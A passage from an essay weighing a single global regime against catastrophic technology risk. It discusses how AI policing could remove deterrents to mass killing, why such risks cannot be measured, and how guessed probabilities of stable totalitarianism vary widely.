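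A further objection was that a regime with immensely powerful AI would have no reason to kill dissenters, because they couldn't threaten it. Bostrom says something similar in an endnote, but adds that AI police and robot workers would remove two current deterrents to mass killing, the danger of revolt and the damage to the economy. People's safety would then depend on the ruler not wanting to kill them, which is much weaker protection than the ruler needing them alive.

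Tabarrok grants that moderately more policing of dangerous technologies could help, and that agreement and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. His argument is therefore much stronger against a single global regime than against shared inspections of a few dangerous technologies.

### Why nobody can measure the probabilities

No one has devastated civilisation since the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945, but this is very weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the risk had been 0.20 per cent throughout, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 would have been 85 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, it would have been 96 per cent. Ruling out a risk of 0.20 per cent by the usual statistical standard would take about 1,500 years without such a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout, which new technology makes very unlikely.

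There is even less evidence about capture, because no single global regime has ever existed. Historians can count how often national governments became tyrannies and how long those tyrannies lasted, but all of those countries had neighbours, and a global regime would have none. Setting up a global regime as an experiment would mean taking the risk that the experiment was meant to measure.

That leaves guesses. 80,000 Hours multiplies three of them to estimate the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century:

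1. There is a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to entrench himself indefinitely.
2. If so, there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody will try.
3. Anyone who tries has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding.

The result is about 0.3 per cent. Doubling each guess would raise it to 2.5 per cent, and halving each would lower it to 0.04 per cent, so fairly small disagreements at each step change the answer about 64-fold. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, the researcher David Althaus gives the same article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly ninety times lower than the present figure. 80,000 Hours says in *Stable totalitarianism* that it had already updated the article in response to feedback, which may explain the difference.

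The estimate also can't simply be applied to a single global regime. The 5 per cent chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist, and under a single regime there would be none. Caplan allowed for this when he guessed the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years: 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Spread evenly, 25 per cent is about 0.03 per cent a year. With this figure in place of the invented 0.10 per cent, the single regime would be better than doing nothing unless capture was more than about five times as bad as catastrophe.

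The break-even points depend on the ratios between the risks, so multiplying every risk in the table by ten would leave them unchanged. People can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous the world is and still agree on which system to choose. Investigators could partly test one of these ratios by planting the same fake violations in a shared monitoring system and a centralised one, then comparing how many each system caught. Researchers tested DNA suppliers in a similar way by ordering disguised influenza fragments from them. Such tests could not show whether the people in charge would give up their power fifty years later.
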